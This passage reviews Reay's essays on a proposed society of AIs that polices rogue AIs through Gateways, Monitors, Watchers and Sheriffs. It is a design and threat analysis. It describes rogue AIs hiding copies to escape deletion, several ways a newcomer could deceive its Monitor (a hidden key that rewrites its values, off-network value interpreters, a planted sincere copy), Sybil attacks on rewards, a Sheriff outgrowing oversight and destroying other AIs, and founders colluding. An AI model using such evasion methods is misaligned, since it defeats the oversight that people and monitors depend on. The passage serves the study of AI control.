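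*Environments for killing AIs* gives reasons to doubt that any posse could be as effective as this arithmetic requires. The essay describes the internet of 2013, where a hunted AI could hide encrypted copies of itself in file-sharing archives and hacked computers. It could also pay an unsuspecting person to install a copy from a disc months later. Reay concludes that wiping every computer in the world at once might not be enough.

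Reay therefore gives the posse the easier task of keeping the rogue off enough powerful machines that it improves more slowly than the posse does. He estimates that about a million local networks, such as those of offices and universities, would matter for this. If they rented out their spare capacity through central systems, those systems could detect missing capacity and cut off infected machines. One commenter doubted that this would work, even after reading all eight essays, because a rogue that can survive deletion could probably also find another way back online. Reay's reply depends on the posse keeping its lead indefinitely, because a hidden copy of the rogue could wait for the posse to fall behind.

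### Gateway, Monitor, Watcher and Sheriff

*Trustworthy Computing* divides the work among four kinds of program. It calls the computers the society controls GlassNet, because their use is transparent, and calls all other computers FogNet.

| Program | Task | What is supposed to keep it under control |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Allots computing power on GlassNet according to agreed rules | It applies the rules mechanically and needs little intelligence |
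| Monitor | Reads the code and data of one member and checks that it complies | Its budget and lifetime are finite |
| Watcher | Looks for AIs running on FogNet | It has a Monitor of its own |
| Sheriff | Investigates a suspected rogue, proposes a response, and carries it out if the posse agrees | It is supposed to shut itself down afterwards |

Each Monitor resembles the watchdog Peter and Paul created, but the burden of proof is on the member. The posse treats an AI as a rogue unless its Monitor can follow what it does. A member must therefore write code its Monitor can understand and slow down its changes and messages if the Monitor falls behind.

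The Watcher can't have a finite task, because a new AI might appear at any time. Reay makes it a full AI with goals that the other members set. To keep it capable without letting it improve itself, the members give it parts of their own code that are some months old and test the result before use. They can also run several Watchers built from different members' code, which would make it harder for one member to compromise them all with a hidden flaw.

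A better Watcher might sometimes make restraint harder. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) summarises a model of firms racing to develop AI. When the firms trust each other moderately, faster detection can tempt each to wait for evidence that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. The equilibrium in which they stop early then disappears, and returns only when detection becomes faster still. AIs deciding whether to slow down could face the same temptation.

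The Gateway is a single point of failure, a part whose failure brings down the whole system. The first essay, *Optimum number of single points of failure*, accepts that some of these cost too much to remove. This one would be especially dangerous because, as Reay acknowledged in *Daimons*, breaking the security of such a network could give an AI an immediate jump in power.

### How a newcomer joins

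Suppose the Watcher catches Clippy hiring criminals to steal passwords for cloud computers. A Sheriff offers to let Clippy either shut down permanently in return for a program that will make an agreed number of paperclips, or join the society in a modified form. If Clippy refuses both, the posse will try to destroy it, and may also commit to reducing the number of paperclips in the world, for example by promoting paperless offices. Published programs can make this last kind of threat credible.

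If Clippy chooses to join, admission works like this:

1. The members prepare a Monitor that may use a fixed number of processor cycles over a fixed number of days. Everyone, including Clippy, inspects its code.
2. When all agree that the code is right, Clippy and the existing members each sign a message to the Gateway. The message contains the Monitor's hash and approves its budget.
3. The Gateway starts the Monitor, which creates its own private and public keys and tells Clippy that it is ready.
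4. Clippy writes a readable version of itself that follows the society's rules, and sends the Monitor a token that lets it read this version.
5. If the Monitor finds that the new version complies, it signals the Gateway, which starts that version on GlassNet. The new Clippy can then tell the old one that the move succeeded.
6. Just before the Monitor's time runs out, a more capable Monitor with its own limited lifetime takes over.

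The signatures in step 2 show that everyone approved the same file, but Clippy still needs attestation or some other evidence that the Gateway started that file. The handover in step 6 extends the earlier induction over versions. An unbroken line of Monitors is evidence that Clippy complied at the start and never made a change that its Monitor couldn't understand. Even an hour's gap between two Monitors would break the induction.

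Clippy could also try to deceive the first Monitor. Reay describes several ways:

- The new version could contain a public key and accept changes to its values from anyone who holds the private key.
- It could regard the old Clippy as its only true author, decide that this author never really wanted the society's rules, and remove them.
- The program that interprets its values could be on FogNet. Reay compares this to a web page containing the words "I like green" and a browser that displays them as "I like purple".
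- The old Clippy could make a copy that knows nothing of the plot. This copy would join sincerely and back up its discoveries with encryption that it believes is secure, but which the old Clippy can break.

Reay's rules address each of these. For example, everything that affects how a member interprets its values must be able to run from GlassNet alone, where the Monitor can read it. The sincere copy is the hardest case because it has no dishonest intention for a Monitor to find. Reay would therefore require members to follow a shared, regularly updated code of practice for risky activities such as keeping discoveries secret.

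He doesn't claim that the list is complete. He relies on deterrence: more advanced versions of the members will examine the records years later, and a member that cheats would have to outwit them too. But this won't deter an AI that expects to have taken control before the records are examined.

### Why a newcomer would believe the posse

Clippy takes a risk by revealing itself, since the founders could have built GlassNet as a trap for new AIs. Reay therefore wants the founders, when they first start the system, to create evidence that would be extremely hard to fake at the time. People at several sites would film themselves starting it from published source code. Inspectors could later visit computers at random to check that they run the same code. The founders would publish the code and videos, or their hashes, so widely that even a very capable AI would struggle to find and alter every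 copy.

The hashes couldn't show that the videos were genuine in the first place, so Clippy would have to trust the witnesses or the inspectors. The evidence would also become outdated, because code that was safe at the start could have changed since.

Clippy also needs to keep some secrets from the other AIs. If they could read all of its code, it would get worse terms, like the seller whose program revealed its lowest price. Reay compares this to sealed bids for a construction contract, where a company that can predict its rival's bid can narrowly undercut it.

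The Monitor has to read that code, so Reay wants to prevent the other AIs from spying on the Monitor. If it ran on one computer in a known place, the Sheriff could attack that computer. Reay proposes spreading the Monitor across many computers and using a network protocol that hides which ones they are. This protects Clippy only if no single computer holds enough of the code to be useful. Reay states this requirement but doesn't supply a protocol.

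### Rewards that later deals could erode

A promise can also lose its value when the posse makes other deals. Suppose the posse promises Clippy resources for making paperclips, then promises the same amount to an AI that wants as few paperclips as possible. The second AI could undo Clippy's gains.

Instead of promising a fixed reward X, Reay suggests promising 5X/N, where N is the number of rogues that eventually make deals before the posse is strong enough not to need any more. The 5 is the posse's best estimate of N. With X = 100, the rewards are:

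| Deals made, N | Reward for each rogue, 5X/N | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 |

Later deals can still reduce Clippy's reward, but Clippy can use the formula to calculate by how much. The other AI can also still spend its 50 on destroying Clippy's paperclips.

Either side can abuse the formula by creating extra claimants. Suppose there are five genuine rogues, and Clippy secretly launches five more AIs with the same goal. N rises to 10 and each reward falls from 100 to 50. Clippy and the five new AIs together receive 300, instead of the 100 Clippy would have received alone, while the other four rogues lose half of their rewards. If the posse launches the five extra AIs instead, it pays only 250 to the genuine rogues and keeps the other 250.

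This is another Sybil attack. Reay proposes that Monitors check the posse's members for such schemes and that near-identical rogues each earn less than a full reward. Reducing the reward requires a test for similarity, which Clippy could try to defeat by giving the copies superficially different goals.

Reay's alternative of rewarding newcomers for what they contribute seems stronger. If Clippy brings 60 computers to GlassNet and the reward is 2 per computer, it gets 120. If it split into six AIs with 10 computers each, each would get 20, still 120 in total. Reay would also reward useful algorithms and data, whose value is harder to measure, although a second copy of the same algorithm would add nothing.

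People might also shut down GlassNet before the posse has kept its promises. If Clippy thinks there is a 30% chance of this, a promise of 100 is worth 70 to it, so the posse must promise about 143 to make the offer worth 100. Reay therefore wants people to settle in advance how the arrangement will end, including how they will choose any AI that takes over afterwards. A more predictable plan reduces the amount the posse must offer.

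*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of superintelligence, raises a more basic objection: people shouldn't let a young AI grow powerful in return for a promise of future benefits, partly because the AI probably won't value keeping promises for its own sake. The posse might likewise break its promise to Clippy once it no longer needs Clippy. Having the Gateway transfer a reward irrevocably at the start avoids most of this risk, as long as the Gateway's code really prevents anyone from taking it back. But the 5X/N payment can't be final until the posse knows N, when it has the least need to pay.

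### Members must stay close in ability

The posse can defeat a rogue only if the rogue isn't too far ahead. *Trustworthy Computing* considers a society of 20 AIs with similar abilities and asks what would happen if one discovered how to use computing power a thousand times as efficiently. Suppose all 20 have equal resources and the other 19 lend the Sheriff 90% of theirs. The Sheriff then has about 17 times the rogue's resources. If performance is proportional to both resources and efficiency, the rogue still outperforms the Sheriff by a factor of almost 60.

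Reay accepts that the posse couldn't rely on winning this contest unless the rogue needed GlassNet for something essential, in which case the Gateway could cut it off. Monitors might notice such a discovery before a member could use it, but they can't see one that an outsider makes on FogNet.

*Don’t put all your eggs in one basket* describes a related threshold, beyond which an AI improves itself faster than others can notice and analyse the changes. Once several members have reached it, the first to go rogue can escape before the rest respond. The agreed pace delays this, and the rule that members may not outrun their Monitors could prevent it if the Monitors keep improving too, though Reay gives no evidence that they could. He presents the society mainly as a way to gain time for people to design a safe long-term AI.

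### The Sheriff may outgrow the posse

Reay considers the Sheriff the hardest part of the design. To catch a rogue that is improving as fast as it can, the Sheriff must improve even faster. Its code may then become too complex for any member or Monitor to check in time. Reay suggests that such a Sheriff might persuade people to give it all of GlassNet, and then destroy the other AIs along with the rogue.

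The protections that apply to Monitors don't work well for a Sheriff. The members can decide in advance how much computing a Monitor gets because they know which AI it has to read, but they can't know how much a Sheriff will need against an opponent that is still improving. They can require the Sheriff to get approval for its plan, but they may not understand the plan.

Reay nevertheless argues that building a safe Sheriff is easier than building an AI that can safely run the world, for two reasons:

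- **The task is short.** A Sheriff can probably work out that the posse wouldn't want it to destroy the Earth to get rid of one rogue. An AI that governs for thousands of years would face much less obvious questions, and would have more time for its understanding of its values to drift.
- **The Sheriff needs only limited improvement.** It has to become capable enough to defeat one rogue, and can stop there.

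He would limit the Sheriff's task to stopping one existing rogue, and the task would end when further effort was no longer worthwhile. A Sheriff permanently responsible for preventing rogues might decide to change people, or the way computers work, so that nobody could create another. A finite goal also partly addresses a concern raised by a commenter on *The advantage of not being open-ended*, that an AI with an unlimited goal would look for ways around a limited budget.

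Reay supports both reasons with argument alone, and neither solves his original problem of how to trust the Sheriff to shut itself down. A Sheriff may know exactly what the posse wants and still not do it. Deciding when further effort is no longer worthwhile also takes judgement, and the Sheriff may be the only one able to make that decision.

Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AIs able to improve themselves would probably fear more capable systems, including improved versions of themselves, and try to avoid creating them. If so, members might keep to the agreed pace more willingly than Reay assumes, and rogues might be rarer. But the posse might also fear its own Sheriff for the same reason, and hesitate to create one until the rogue was too far ahead.

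### Collusion among the founders

The founders could follow every step of the admission procedure and still agree privately to exploit newcomers. The videos of the first start wouldn't reveal a plan made later. Reay relies on the Monitors to detect such a plan, since each founder has one too and all members can inspect its code. However, the founders would have written the first Monitors and the standards those Monitors apply. One commenter on *Trustworthy Computing* thought internal enforcement might still be open to corruption, though less fragile than relying on an AI's goals alone.

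People are another safeguard, because they help set the Gateway's rules and can ask each AI for its opinion of the others. Reay argues that for this purpose most of the AIs need only be honest advisers, which is easier to achieve than perfect values. But if the founders collude, their answers will agree, and people may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

The rules for changing GlassNet matter too. If a majority of members could change how the Gateway allots computing power, 11 founders in a society of 20 could admit newcomers honestly and later vote to reduce the newcomers' share. Giving every member a veto would prevent this, but it would also let a rogue with one accomplice in the posse block any action against it.
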